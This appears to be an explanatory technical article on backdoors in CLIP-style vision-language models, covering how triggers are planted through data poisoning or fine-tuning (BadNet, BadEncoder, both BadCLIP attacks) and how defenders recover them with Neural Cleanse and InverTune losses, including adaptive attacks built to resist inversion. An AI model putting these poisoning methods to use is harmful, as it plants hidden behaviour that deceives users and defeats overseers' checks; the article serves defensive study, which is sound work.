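# Backdoor triggers in contrastive vision-language models: how they are recovered and how poisoned models are detected

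## What is a backdoor in a model such as CLIP, and how does it get there?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Developers have since built it into web search, content moderation and many larger systems that connect pictures with words. A backdoor in such a model is a link that an attacker has planted between a visual pattern, called the trigger, and a text of the attacker's choice, called the target. Any image that contains the trigger gets a high score with the target, while other images get roughly the scores they should. For example, a photograph of a dog matches "dog" until a small square of noise is added to the corner, which makes it match "mushroom" instead.

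Ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary images do not contain the trigger. Defenders therefore have to search for a pattern they have never seen, and their methods rely heavily on how CLIP computes its scores.

### How CLIP compares images with text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. Because both encoders write into the same space, an image and a sentence become two vectors that one can compare directly, and CLIP does so by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

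$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, even a good match between a photo and its caption has a value well below 1, so a text's value matters only relative to those of the other candidate texts.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–caption pairs. The task was to predict which caption goes with which image. Take a batch of N pairs, and write s_ij for the similarity between image i and caption j. Training then lowers the loss

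$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

together with a mirror-image term that picks the right image for each caption. The loss falls when an image moves closer to its own caption and further from the other N − 1 captions in the batch, hence the name contrastive training. The number τ is the temperature, which CLIP learns along with everything else. At no point does anyone supply a label such as "dog". The only information is that this picture appeared with this sentence, and a false pair pulls on the encoders in the same way as a true one.

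Once trained, CLIP can classify images into categories for which nobody trained it specifically. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a prompt, for instance "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each prompt t_i into an embedding. For a new image x, with f as the image encoder, g as the text encoder and K classes, the probability of class i is

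$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

This is a softmax, which turns the K similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. A smaller τ gives a sharper distribution. τ and the prompt wording also affect how well a defender can search for a trigger.

Whoever uses CLIP writes the list of classes and can change it without changing the model. Some users don't use text at all and instead train their own small classifier on the image encoder's embeddings. An attacker who poisons CLIP usually can't control which of these methods users will choose or which classes they will list.

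### A planted match instead of a wrong label

Researchers first studied backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, which assign each image a label from a fixed list. To poison a classifier, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them with the target class. In fitting these examples, the network learns to predict the target class when the trigger is present.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that contrastive training can fit a false image–caption pair by having the image encoder move the image towards the caption, the text encoder move the caption towards the image, or a mixture of the two. All of these fit the data equally well, but an attacker who wants triggered images to be misclassified needs the image encoder to change. Even then, the attacker only influences the image's embedding and can't control whether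 a classifier built later will put that embedding in the desired class.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) locates the backdoor in the geometry of the embeddings, not merely in the boundaries between output classes. In the CLIP models that Carlini and Terzis trained, the embeddings of two unrelated clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while those of two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, whatever else the images showed.

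A backdoor also shifts the similarities between images and texts. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, NDSS, February 2026) reports these similarities for ten classes in a poisoned CLIP. Triggered images from the nine non-target classes scored between 7.8 and 13.8 with the text of their own class, and between 23.2 and 24.3 with the target's text (the scale appears to be cosine similarity times 100). After a softmax with a small temperature τ, this gap leaves almost no probability for the true class.

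Sun and colleagues tested three attacks on two architectures and found that the triggered images formed their own cluster, close to the target's text but apart from photographs of the target. In every case, at most 0.10% of the triggered images lay nearest to images of the target class.

CLIP's open vocabulary makes it harder for a defender to find a backdoor's target. With an ordinary classifier of 1,000 labels, the defender can test each label in turn. CLIP accepts any text, so the target may be a phrase or a whole sentence, and there is no complete list to test. Any scanner therefore has to start from a candidate set of plausible classes or captions, which may not include the real target.

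### Where the backdoor can sit

Poisoning the pre-training data is the way to plant a backdoor that requires the least access. Web-scale training sets are collected automatically and nobody reviews the pairs, so anyone who can post captioned images online may end up contributing to one. To test how much poison this would take, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. With 300 poisoned pairs, 0.01% of the data, the trigger worked about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. Three pairs were enough in 40% of attempts at a narrower goal, getting one particular image misclassified as one particular class. Earlier attacks on supervised models that kept the training labels plausible had needed about 1% of the data on average. Carlini and Terzis estimate that at rates like that, an attacker would have had to alter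 a million images in CLIP's own training set, which they call unrealistic.

When Carlini and Terzis fixed the number of poisoned pairs at 300, the backdoor stayed about as strong whether the dataset held 50,000 pairs or 3 million. Larger models learned the backdoor more reliably than small ones. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy. The backdoor experiments stopped at 3 million pairs, less than a hundredth of what CLIP trained on, so applying these results to web-scale models assumes that the trend continues. Carlini and Terzis also left open why the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while a linear classifier on the same embeddings was not.

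An attacker with more control can instead alter a model after it has been pre-trained. This attacker is probably whoever publishes the checkpoint, the file of trained weights that others download and build on. BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, changes only the image encoder's weights and uses no captions. The altered encoder gives images containing the trigger embeddings close to the target's, while the embeddings of other images stay close to what they were.

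*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also fine-tunes a clean pre-trained CLIP, but with image–text pairs. Liang and colleagues reasoned that detectors pick up large departures from a clean model, so they used a patch that an unmodified CLIP already places near the target's text. Fine-tuning then changes the weights only slightly, which distinguishes BadCLIP (Liang) from other attacks and makes it a standard hard case for defences.

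A different attack, also called *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023), leaves both encoders unchanged. It exploits prompt learning, in which a developer adapts CLIP by replacing the handwritten words around the class name with numerical vectors trained on a few examples per class. In the version attacked, a small neural network generates these vectors from each image's embedding. The poisoned network behaves normally on clean images, but when the trigger is present it generates vectors that move the target class's text embedding towards the image's embedding. The trigger therefore changes both of the embeddings that CLIP compares. Checking that the encoder files are identical to OpenAI's would not reveal the backdoor. The threat in this case comes from a third party that sells or offers the adaptation.

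Bai and colleagues used 16 training images per class and tested on 11 datasets. On classes used to train the prompts, the poisoned model averaged 79.55% accuracy on clean images, against 69.34% for plain CLIP with handwritten prompts, so a buyer comparing accuracy on those classes would have preferred the poisoned model. The trigger succeeded 99.52% of the time. On classes absent from the training data, it still succeeded 99.02% of the time, but clean accuracy was 69.86%, below plain CLIP's 74.22%.

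Swapping encoders between poisoned and clean models can show which encoder contains a backdoor. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026, preprint) did this with CLIP and measured how often the resulting models classified triggered images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, as the target. For BadEncoder, the rate was 99.98% with a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder. With the reverse combination it was 9.88%, about chance. BadCLIP (Liang) and pre-training poisoning in the manner of Carlini and Terzis gave nearly the same figures. All three backdoors therefore sit in the image encoder, even though two of them are introduced through image–text pairs.

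BadCLIP (Bai), by contrast, succeeded 100% of the time when the poisoned prompt network and the trigger were used together, and about 10% of the time with either one alone. Xiang and colleagues conclude that this backdoor exists only in the combination. But they also report that the attack succeeded fully when a downstream system reused the visual features. This is hard to reconcile with an unmodified image encoder unless the trigger alone moves the image embeddings a long way.

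### Trigger types, and how to measure a backdoor

Most tests of defences draw from the same small set of triggers, several of which researchers first devised for ordinary classifiers. The simplest is the patch, a small square that covers part of the image. Others alter the whole image by blending in a second image at low strength, adding sinusoidal stripes, or warping it slightly. BadCLIP (Bai) adds faint noise across the entire image and limits how much each pixel value can change, so that people do not notice it. A word in a text query can also serve as a trigger, but the tests discussed here put the trigger in the image.

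Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, because a high ASR is the goal of the attack and people are unlikely to use a model with low clean accuracy.

Sun and colleagues measured both for six attacks on a CLIP whose image encoder was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The task was to classify images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and the target class was always "mushroom".

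| Attack | Trigger in this test | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 16 × 16 patch of noise in the bottom-right corner | 58.21% | 87.73% |
| Blended | Full-size noise image mixed in at 20% | 58.74% | 96.35% |
| SIG | Sinusoidal stripes | 58.30% | 82.57% |
| WaNet | Warp | 58.64% | 96.18% |
| BadEncoder | 16 × 16 white patch | 53.10% | 80.13% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | Patch optimised for the target | 58.32% | 98.36% |

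The model backdoored with BadCLIP (Liang) classified about 98% of triggered images as mushrooms, while still classifying 58.32% of clean images correctly. Only BadEncoder's clean accuracy, 53%, stands out, and a user without a clean model for comparison would have trouble concluding anything from it.

The poisoning rate in these tests was 0.3%, except for BadEncoder, which has no poisoning rate because it does not mix bad pairs into a training set. The 0.3% rate is not really comparable with the 0.01% of Carlini and Terzis, because Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an existing CLIP, while Carlini and Terzis trained a model from scratch. Sun and colleagues used 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned, compared with 300 poisoned pairs for Carlini and Terzis.

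An ASR is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes and the task. With ten classes, a clean model already assigns about a tenth of triggered images to the target, as the encoder swaps showed, but on ImageNet it assigns almost none. The task matters even more. When Sun and colleagues used triggered images to retrieve captions, and counted a success if target-related text appeared in the top ten results, BadCLIP (Liang) reached 99.28%. In the image–text retrieval test of Xiang and colleagues, which they group with text-query searches, the same type of attack had a success rate of 0.0001. A poisoned image encoder is much more dangerous when it receives triggered images than when the attacker can only influence the text.

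### What a defender can ask

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean checking whether a model is poisoned, whether a particular training pair is poisoned, or whether a particular input carries a trigger. These checks require different kinds of access and are done at different times.

Anyone who has downloaded a checkpoint or bought an adapted classifier faces the question of whether the model has a backdoor. According to Sun and colleagues, such a defender often has only the suspect model, without the poisoned data or any knowledge of the target. Trigger inversion is designed for this situation. It uses gradient descent to search for a pattern that makes the model behave as if its trigger were present, so it requires access to the weights and usually some clean images to try patterns on. For BadCLIP (Bai), the defender has to examine the complete classifier with its prompt network, because the encoders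 alone are clean.

Whoever assembles a training set can check individual pairs and remove suspicious ones before they do damage. Screening methods look for statistical anomalies, unusual activations inside a network, or odd clusters among the examples. Web datasets are cleaned automatically, but Carlini and Terzis stress that this cleaning is meant to remove duplicates and label noise, not to provide security. Someone who has only the finished checkpoint cannot screen the training pairs.

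The operator of a running system can check inputs as they arrive. This may stop a triggered image even if no one knows the backdoor's origin or target. However, there is nothing to detect until an attacker uses the trigger, and the poisoned model stays in place.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A model pre-trained on clean data may still have been backdoored during fine-tuning, and finding no trigger in a thousand inputs does not show that a model is clean, because most inputs to a poisoned model have no trigger either.

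## How is a trigger recovered when the target text is known?

In practice, a defender with a suspect CLIP model must first find the text the attacker chose. Once that text is known, trigger inversion becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. Researchers had solved a version of this problem for image classifiers before anyone backdoored CLIP, and the CLIP methods reuse most components of those earlier solutions.

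### Neural Cleanse: the smallest change that works

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the approach for ordinary image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It relies on the idea that a backdoor acts as a shortcut from every other class to the target, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains. Making a clean classifier label every photograph "stop sign" requires changing a large part of each photograph, but if "stop sign" is the target of a backdoor, changing a few pixels in the right arrangement is enough. A defender can therefore search for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign a given label to all images, and check whether that change is suspiciously small.

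A mask m and a pattern Δ describe the change. Stamping them on an image x gives

$$\tilde{x}=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. A value of 0.2 gives a mixture of 20% pattern and 80% image. In the terms of *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), which describes a later scanner for classifiers, the mask decides the trigger's shape and position and the pattern decides its pixel values.

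For a classifier F and a label y, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(F(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the classifier's output for the stamped images is from y. The second is the sum of all mask values, so it grows with the area the trigger covers. Gradient descent changes only m and Δ, while the model's weights stay fixed. It can optimize the mask because each mask value can be anything between 0 and 1. If a pixel could only be in or out of the trigger, the loss would have no gradient with respect to the mask.

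Without the mask penalty, the search would be pointless because covering every image completely with a picture of a stop sign satisfies the first term in any decent classifier, poisoned or not. Other penalties are possible, and each reflects a guess about what triggers look like. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) gives the general form of the objective and mentions penalties based on norms, which limit the size and magnitude of the change, and on total variation, which favours smooth patterns.

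Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting triggers. It divides each size's distance from the median size by a constant times the median of those distances. A label whose trigger is far smaller than the rest is the suspected target. This comparison needs a complete list of labels, which CLIP doesn't have, but the search for a single label can still be used on CLIP.

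The K-Arm scanner adds a stricter acceptance rule, keeping a trigger only if more than 99% of the stamped images are classified as the target label and the trigger is smaller than the best one so far. It can also look for a trigger that works only on images of one class, by optimising on images from that class alone. The CLIP methods below all look for triggers that work on any image.

### Replacing the label with a text embedding

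CLIP has no output unit for "stop sign", but the search can use the caption's embedding in place of a label because the embedding stays fixed. The gradient runs back from the similarity score through the image encoder to the mask and the pattern.

The simplest version comes from the appendix of a paper that is mainly about finding poisoned training images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, adapted Neural Cleanse by replacing the classification loss with the similarity between the stamped image and the target caption t*. With f as the image encoder and g as the text encoder, as before, the objective is

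$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ -\mathrm{sim}\big(f(\tilde{x}),g(t^{*})\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big)$$

The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign. As written, it would push images away from the caption, so it only makes sense if the similarity is maximised. Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is low for a solid block and high for scattered dots, so penalising it steers the search towards connected shapes and away from the pixel-level noise that gradient descent on images tends to produce.

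Huang and colleagues set α to 0.0001 and β to 70. It is hard to tell from these values which penalty matters more, because that depends on whether the code sums or averages over pixels. They ran 250 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.05. They set both of Adam's averaging parameters to 0.1, far below the usual values, so each step depended almost entirely on the current gradient. They used the same mask for all three colour channels.

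The mask started at 1 everywhere, so the stamped image was at first just the pattern, whatever the photograph underneath, and the search began by looking for a whole picture that matched the caption. The mask penalty then uncovered the photograph wherever the pattern didn't improve the match enough. A full mask on a 224 × 224 pixel image sums to 50,176. If the penalty is a plain sum, its weighted value starts at about 5, while cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the pressure to shrink the mask is strong from the start.

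A search like this can also find a partly effective pattern when there is no backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested this with "a photo of great white shark", a caption for which they had no reason to suspect a trigger. Two attempts produced patterns with ASRs of 45.37% and 13.09% on ImageNet. Both are well below the 92.38% for a caption that the model had learned from hundreds of near-identical web images of a birthday cake, but 45% is high for a target that nobody planted. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake images and the shark searches started from random values. The two shark runs used the same settings but differed by 32 points, so the starting point evidently matters.

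Part of the difficulty may lie in the objective. It rewards high similarity to the target, whereas zero-shot classification depends on whether the target scores higher than the other classes. A pattern that looks vaguely like a shark can raise the score of "great white shark" but raise the score of "tiger shark" even more. The objective then improves, but the image is still not classified as a great white shark.

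### InverTune's four losses

InverTune, a defence by Sun and colleagues, scores the target against other texts. It inverts the trigger using the same stamping formula, but its loss has four parts.

The first part is the alignment loss. For N candidate classes with prompts t_j it is

$$L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}),g(t^{*}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

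with τ = 0.07. It falls when the stamped image moves closer to the target's text and also when it moves away from the texts of other classes, which deals with the tiger shark. Sun and colleagues argue that inversion methods for classifiers can't be applied directly to CLIP, because its backdoors depend on relative positions in a space that images and texts share. The contrast is smaller than it sounds. For a fixed list of classes, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that zero-shot CLIP gives to the target, which is the usual classification loss. Together with a mask penalty, it amounts to Neural Cleanse on a zero-shot classifier. The real additions are the two terms in the middle.

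One of them limits how far the trigger moves the image's embedding:

$$L_{\text{emb}}=\left\lVert\frac{f(\tilde{x})}{\lVert f(\tilde{x})\rVert_2}-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

Alongside the alignment loss, the search minimizes the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the stamped and the original image, after scaling both to length 1. This is meant to keep stamped images from shifting too far towards the target's text, and so to preserve the structure of the embedding space. The two losses conflict, because an image's embedding can't move to the target's text without leaving its original position. The search therefore has to find a pattern that reaches the target with as little movement as possible. Such a pattern should exist in a poisoned model, since the attacker trained the image encoder to provide one.

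The other addition compares the images themselves:

$$L_{\text{sim}}=1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde{x},x)$$

SSIM (structural similarity) is a standard score for how alike two images look, with 1 meaning identical. Sun and colleagues include it because they assume an attacker wants triggered images to look normal. That assumption holds only loosely when the trigger is a visible patch.

The last part is the mask penalty from Neural Cleanse, L_mask = ‖m‖₁. Sun and colleagues add it because an image can score well on overall similarity while the trigger in it is still easy to see. The complete objective is

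$$L=5.0\,L_{\text{align}}+0.5\,L_{\text{emb}}+1.0\,L_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,L_{\text{mask}}$$

There is no total variation term, so nothing here favours smooth patterns directly.

In their 2025 preprint, Sun and colleagues spell out the procedure. It begins with a random mask and a random pattern, and it computes the embeddings of all the class prompts once, in advance. The mask has separate values for red, green and blue, so the trigger can alter one colour of a pixel and leave the others alone. The program then repeats these steps:

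1. Draw a batch of clean images and stamp each with the current mask and pattern.
2. Compute the embeddings of the stamped images and compare them with the text embeddings.
3. Calculate the four losses and move the mask and pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted total.
4. Cut off mask values outside the range from 0 to 1, and pattern values outside the range that CLIP's preprocessing can produce.

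The search again uses Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01, and usually converges within a few hundred steps. The clean images came from a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, whereas the attacks used captioned web images. Inversion took about an hour on one RTX 4090 consumer graphics card, half the running time of the whole defence.

### How well the recovered triggers work

Sun and colleagues inverted all six attacks on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, with "mushroom" as the target, and stamped the recovered triggers on images to measure their ASR. They then repeated the inversion with different weights. The table gives the ASR of the original triggers, the recovered triggers, and the triggers recovered with one loss term removed.

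| Attack | Original trigger | Recovered, all terms | No alignment | No embedding term | No visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 87.73% | 83.73% | 0.05% | 86.63% | 90.73% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 90.21% | 0.02% | 24.97% | 13.83% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 76.38% | 0.02% | 10.05% | 7.20% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 90.81% | 0.04% | 37.33% | 38.34% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 75.58% | 0.83% | 57.99% | 75.93% |
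| BadCLIP (Liang) | 98.36% | 89.72% | 0.01% | 46.86% | 61.52% |

With all four terms, the recovered triggers come within 4 to 9 points of the originals. The gap is largest for BadCLIP (Liang), at 8.64 points, but the recovered trigger still works on nine images out of ten. None of the recovered triggers would pass K-Arm's 99% test, but neither would the originals, so a threshold meant for ordinary classifiers doesn't transfer to CLIP.

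Without the alignment term, the ASR is below 1% for every attack, because no other term in the loss depends on the target. Lowering the term's weight from 5.0 to 1.0 reduces the ASR to between 37% and 73%. Raising the weight to 20 increases the ASR by a few points for most attacks, but Sun and colleagues report that the triggers then start to lose visual quality.

The last two columns are harder to explain. For Blended and SIG, the ASR collapses when either term is missing, even though both terms constrain the search and an optimiser with fewer constraints should be able to reach at least as low an alignment loss. Either the optimiser fails to reach that loss, or it finds patterns that suit the images it optimises on and fail on new ones. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

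Sun and colleagues conclude that removing any of the first three terms notably degrades the recovered trigger. Their results support this for four of the attacks, but removing either of the middle terms raises the ASR for BadNet, and BadEncoder does no worse without visual similarity. The embedding term can also be weighted too heavily. Raising its weight from 0.5 to 5.0 lowers the ASR for BadCLIP (Liang) to 57.17%.

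These comparisons use one target and one architecture, with one result per setting, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The drops for Blended and SIG are too large to be due to chance.

### Why the recovered pattern need not look like the trigger

The loss doesn't include the attacker's trigger. Apart from the penalties, it depends only on where stamped images land in the embedding space, and an image encoder maps many different images to nearly the same point. Any pattern that moves images to the target and keeps the penalties low is therefore a valid solution, so gradient descent may settle on one other than the attacker's trigger.

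When the BadNet trigger is recovered without the visual similarity term, the recovered pattern has an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.73%, compared with 87.73% for the actual trigger. The higher rate shows that the pattern is not an exact copy of the trigger.

Sun and colleagues planted two BadCLIP (Liang) triggers in one model, one for "mushroom" and one for "lemon", then inverted only the mushroom trigger. The recovered pattern made "mushroom" the top prediction for 85.56% of images. It made "lemon" the top prediction for only 3.36%, but put it among the top three for 77.90% and among the top ten for 96.29%. The search had found a direction that promotes both backdoors' targets, and there is no obvious reason why a copy of the mushroom patch would do that.

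Sun and colleagues look for a pattern that activates the backdoor, and say they aren't trying to reproduce the physical trigger. They use the pattern to repair the model, so its appearance doesn't matter. It would be less useful to someone searching a dataset for the attacker's images.

For the three patch attacks (BadNet, BadEncoder and BadCLIP (Liang)), the recovered trigger appears in the lower right corner, where the attacker put the patch. The evidence is a set of example images, with no measure of how well the recovered and original shapes overlap. Still, the mask started from random values across the whole image, so it is unlikely to have ended up in the correct corner by chance.

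On a clean CLIP, the same procedure produced patterns with an ASR of only 0.06% for "wool" and 0.17% for "desktop computer", which suggests that the high ASR on the backdoored model isn't just a sign that the search is good at fooling CLIP in general. These results differ sharply from the shark patterns of Huang and colleagues, which suggests that how much a search finds without a backdoor depends heavily on the loss and its settings. Two clean-model targets are too few to say how often InverTune would produce a strong pattern by accident.

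Sun and colleagues also tested two attacks designed with knowledge of the inversion method to resist it. The recovered trigger still reached an ASR of 95.77% for one attack, but only 63.51% for the other, whose original trigger reached 99.34%. An attacker who knows the method can therefore make the recovered trigger considerably weaker, though neither attack hid the backdoor completely.

### Patches, noise and warps

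Using the mask penalty assumes that the trigger covers a small part of the image. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels in a CLIP image, about half a percent. If the mask is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, its values add up to 256 per colour channel. The Blended attack mixes noise into the whole image at 20%, which corresponds exactly to a mask of 0.2 everywhere, with values that add up to about 10,000 per channel. The penalty for the true Blended trigger is roughly 39 times the penalty for the true patch, even though the noise may be harder for a person to see.

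The effect shows up when Sun and colleagues vary the weight of the mask penalty:

| Attack | Trigger | 0.005 | 0.01 (default) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Patch | 81.70% | 83.73% | 48.75% | 43.32% |
| BadEncoder | Patch | 77.13% | 75.58% | 65.23% | 62.52% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | Patch | 91.13% | 89.72% | 59.86% | 20.83% |
| Blended | Whole image | 93.97% | 90.21% | 20.02% | 10.02% |
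| SIG | Whole image | 80.10% | 76.38% | 12.44% | 0.05% |
| WaNet | Whole image | 92.38% | 90.81% | 30.06% | 20.03% |

At a weight of 0.05, the recovered triggers for the three image-wide attacks lose between 61 and 70 points of ASR, while those for the patches lose between 10 and 35. Pressure to keep the trigger small clearly harms the search for image-wide triggers much more, although at 0.1 the BadCLIP (Liang) patch fares about as badly as WaNet. Halving the default weight improves the result for every attack except BadNet. Sun and colleagues report that at a weight of zero the mask can't train and the optimisation collapses, but they give no figures. It isn't obvious why it collapses, since the mask also affects the other three losses through the stamped image.

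Besides the mismatch in size, the stamping formula changes pixels differently from some attacks. With a fixed mask and pattern, it changes a pixel by m(Δ − x), which depends on the pixel's own value x. The SIG attack adds the same stripes to every image, apart from clipping at black and white, so the formula can only approximate it. A warp fits even less well, because it moves pixels. The value at a given spot then depends on nearby pixels in the original image, which no fixed pattern can copy.

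The recovered trigger for WaNet, the warping attack, has the highest ASR of the six at the default settings, 90.81%. A mask and pattern can't reproduce the warp, so the search must have found a different trigger that sends images to the same target. In the preprint, Sun and colleagues claim that the mask and pattern can reconstruct even global transformations, and that the recovered triggers for image-wide attacks reproduce the expected spread over several regions. In the published version, they more cautiously call these patterns "irregular yet distinct", which fits better with what a mask and pattern can express.

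A defender who relies on mask size, as Neural Cleanse does, could therefore miss an image-wide trigger, because a pattern that works in its place may need a mask too large to look suspicious. Relying on the recovered pattern's ASR is less restrictive, since measuring it takes only clean images and the target text. The defender doesn't know in advance whether the trigger is a patch or a warp, but can run the search with several weights for the mask penalty and compare the results. Each run takes about an hour.

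## How do prompts and temperature change the search?

A defender who knows the target still has to choose which texts to compare each stamped image with, and the temperature τ that scales the resulting similarities in the loss. These choices determine in which direction and how strongly each step of the search moves an image's embedding, though papers on trigger inversion tend to cover them in a sentence or less.

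### The gradient of the alignment loss

InverTune's alignment loss is the negative logarithm of the target's softmax probability. Write s_j for the cosine similarity between a stamped image and the text of class j, and p_j for the probability of that class. For one image and N candidate classes, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{s_{\text{target}}}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_j/\tau)$$

The first term depends only on the target's similarity and changes with it at a rate of −1/τ. The second depends on every similarity, including the target's, and changes with each at a rate of p_j/τ. Adding the two gives

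$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{target}}}=-\frac{1-p_{\text{target}}}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{p_j}{\tau}\quad\text{for each rival } j$$

Gradient descent pushes the target's similarity up with strength (1 − p_target)/τ and each rival's similarity down with strength p_j/τ. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_target, so the total push against the rivals always equals the push towards the target. The temperature τ affects both the strength of this push and how it is divided among the rivals.

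With a very small τ, the softmax gives almost all the probability to the class with the highest similarity. While that class is a rival, the search raises the target's similarity and lowers that rival's, each with a gradient of about 1/τ, and the other classes have almost no effect. Once the target has a clear lead, p_target is close to 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes.

With a very large τ, all N probabilities are close to 1/N. Every rival then gets the same small push, however near or far it is from the target, and the push continues after the target has won. In the limit, the loss measures different things:

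$$\tau L\to\max\Big(0,\ \max_{j\neq\text{target}}s_j-s_{\text{target}}\Big)\ \text{ as }\tau\to 0$$

$$\tau\,(L-\log N)\to\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j-s_{\text{target}}\ \text{ as }\tau\to\infty$$

When the temperature is very low, the search only has to make the target's similarity higher than all the others, but when it is very high, the search has to raise the target's similarity as far above the average as possible.

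τ never changes which class wins, because dividing all similarities by the same positive number leaves their order intact. Two defenders who test the same pattern on the same images will therefore measure the same ASR, whatever τ they use. They may still arrive at different patterns, since their searches follow different gradients.

### A worked example

Sun and colleagues published similarities for ten classes in a CLIP poisoned with BadCLIP (Liang). For one of the nine non-target classes, triggered images had a similarity of 0.233 with the target's text and between 0.055 and 0.087 with the other nine texts (after dividing the published values by 100). The images' own class was only fourth among these nine rivals, at 0.079. Putting the ten numbers into the formulas gives:

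| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability | 11.5% | 51.5% | 99.9998% |
| Loss | 2.16 | 0.66 | 0.000002 |
| Push towards the target | 0.88 | 6.9 | 0.0002 |
| Strongest rival's share of the push | 11.3% | 13.2% | 26.1% |
| Weakest rival's share of the push | 10.9% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

The backdoor has clearly worked here, since the target's similarity is more than 2.5 times that of the next closest class. But at τ = 1, the target's probability is barely above the 10% it would have if all ten classes were equally likely. The search would therefore keep optimizing the trigger, and would give the other nine classes nearly equal weight.

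At τ = 0.01, these images would add almost no push to the search. If the method penalizes the trigger's size or visibility, those penalties would then shrink the trigger until the target's lead became small enough for the push to return. At τ = 0.07, with the same lead, the push is still about half its maximum of 1/0.07.

The differences are larger at the start of a search, when the image is less similar to the target than to its true class. In an invented example, a clean photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.22 to "dog" and 0.08 to the target and to each of eight other classes. At τ = 0.01, the push has a strength of about 100, and more than 99.99% of it is against "dog". At τ = 0.07, the strength is 13, and 48% is against "dog". At τ = 1, the strength is 0.9, and only 13% is against "dog", hardly more than an equal share, even though "dog" is the only class with a higher similarity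 than the target.

### Which temperature do the methods use?

Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn τ during training, starting from 0.07. To prevent unstable training, they capped the multiplier on the similarities, 1/τ, at 100, so τ can't go below 0.01.

Sun and colleagues use τ = 0.07 for inversion and justify it as a value validated by earlier work, including the CLIP paper. But in CLIP, 0.07 was the starting value for training, not a value chosen for the finished model. If the suspect model's own τ has reached the cap, InverTune searches with a value seven times larger. This is acceptable because τ doesn't affect the predictions, and a larger value keeps the gradient from vanishing as soon as the target leads, but the choice of 0.07 needs a justification other than that earlier work.

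Changing τ also changes the weight of the alignment loss relative to the other losses. If alignment were the only loss, the factor 1/τ in its gradient would cancel out, because Adam divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size. InverTune adds three other losses whose gradients don't depend on τ, so the factor doesn't cancel.

While the target's probability is near zero, the weighted push is about the alignment weight divided by the temperature τ, which is 5.0/0.07, or 71. Lowering the weight from 5.0 to 1.0 reduces the push to 14, and this change made the recovered triggers much weaker. Keeping the weight at 5.0 but raising τ to 1 would reduce the push to 5, which would probably make the triggers weaker still.

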